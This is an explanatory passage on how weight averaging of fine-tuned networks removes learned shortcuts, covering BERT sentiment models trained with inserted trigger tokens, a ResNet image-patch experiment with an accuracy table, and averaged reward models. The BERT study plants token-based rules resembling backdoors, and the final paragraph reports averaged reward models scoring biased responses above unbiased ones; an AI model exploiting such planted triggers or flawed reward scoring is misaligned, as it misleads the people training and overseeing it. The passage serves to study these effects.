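Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT to judge whether film reviews were positive. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens and set the label by a rule, such as which of two tokens came first. When they averaged two networks that had learned different rules, the averaged network still judged reviews well but had largely lost both rules. When the networks had one rule in common, the average kept it with a small loss of accuracy. An average of six networks with six different rules followed each rule at about chance level and judged ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual networks did.

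They also tried biases closer to those in real data. They trained one tweet classifier on data in which the label correlated with the author's gender, and another on data in which it correlated with the author's age. Averaging reduced measured bias by up to 68% without harming accuracy.

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, ran a similar test on images. They pretrained a small ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned copies on images that had, half the time, a small patch indicating the class. One kind of patch used colour and the other a black-and-white pattern. The table gives accuracies in per cent for copies trained separately from the same start:

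| Test images | First network | Average | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patch, which only the first had learned | 98.6 | 65.0 | 59.4 |
| Colour patch, which both had learned | 98.5 | 96.7 | 98.5 |
| No patch, for the pair with different patches | 60.9 | 60.9 | 60.8 |

With the colour patch present, the average of the two networks scored only four points more than it did without any patch, so it had nearly lost the colour shortcut, which only the first network had learned. It kept almost all of the shortcut that both had learned. The average lost less of the colour shortcut when the second network continued training from the first instead of from the pretrained weights, and it still scored 79.7% with the colour patch. WiSE-FT also averages a network with a further-trained version of itself, so it may remove fewer of the shortcuts that its members do not share.

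Both results agree with the theory that averaging favours shared features. But averaging should also weaken an invariant feature that only one network has learned. Joining the representations would keep that feature, along with every shortcut the networks have learned. Weight averaging in effect selects features by how many networks have them, so it helps only if invariant features are shared more widely than spurious ones.

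The same condition applies to *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. As training changes the language model, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models, partly to cope with this shift. But in *Alignment Tampering* (2026), reward models averaged this way gave biased responses higher scores than unbiased ones.
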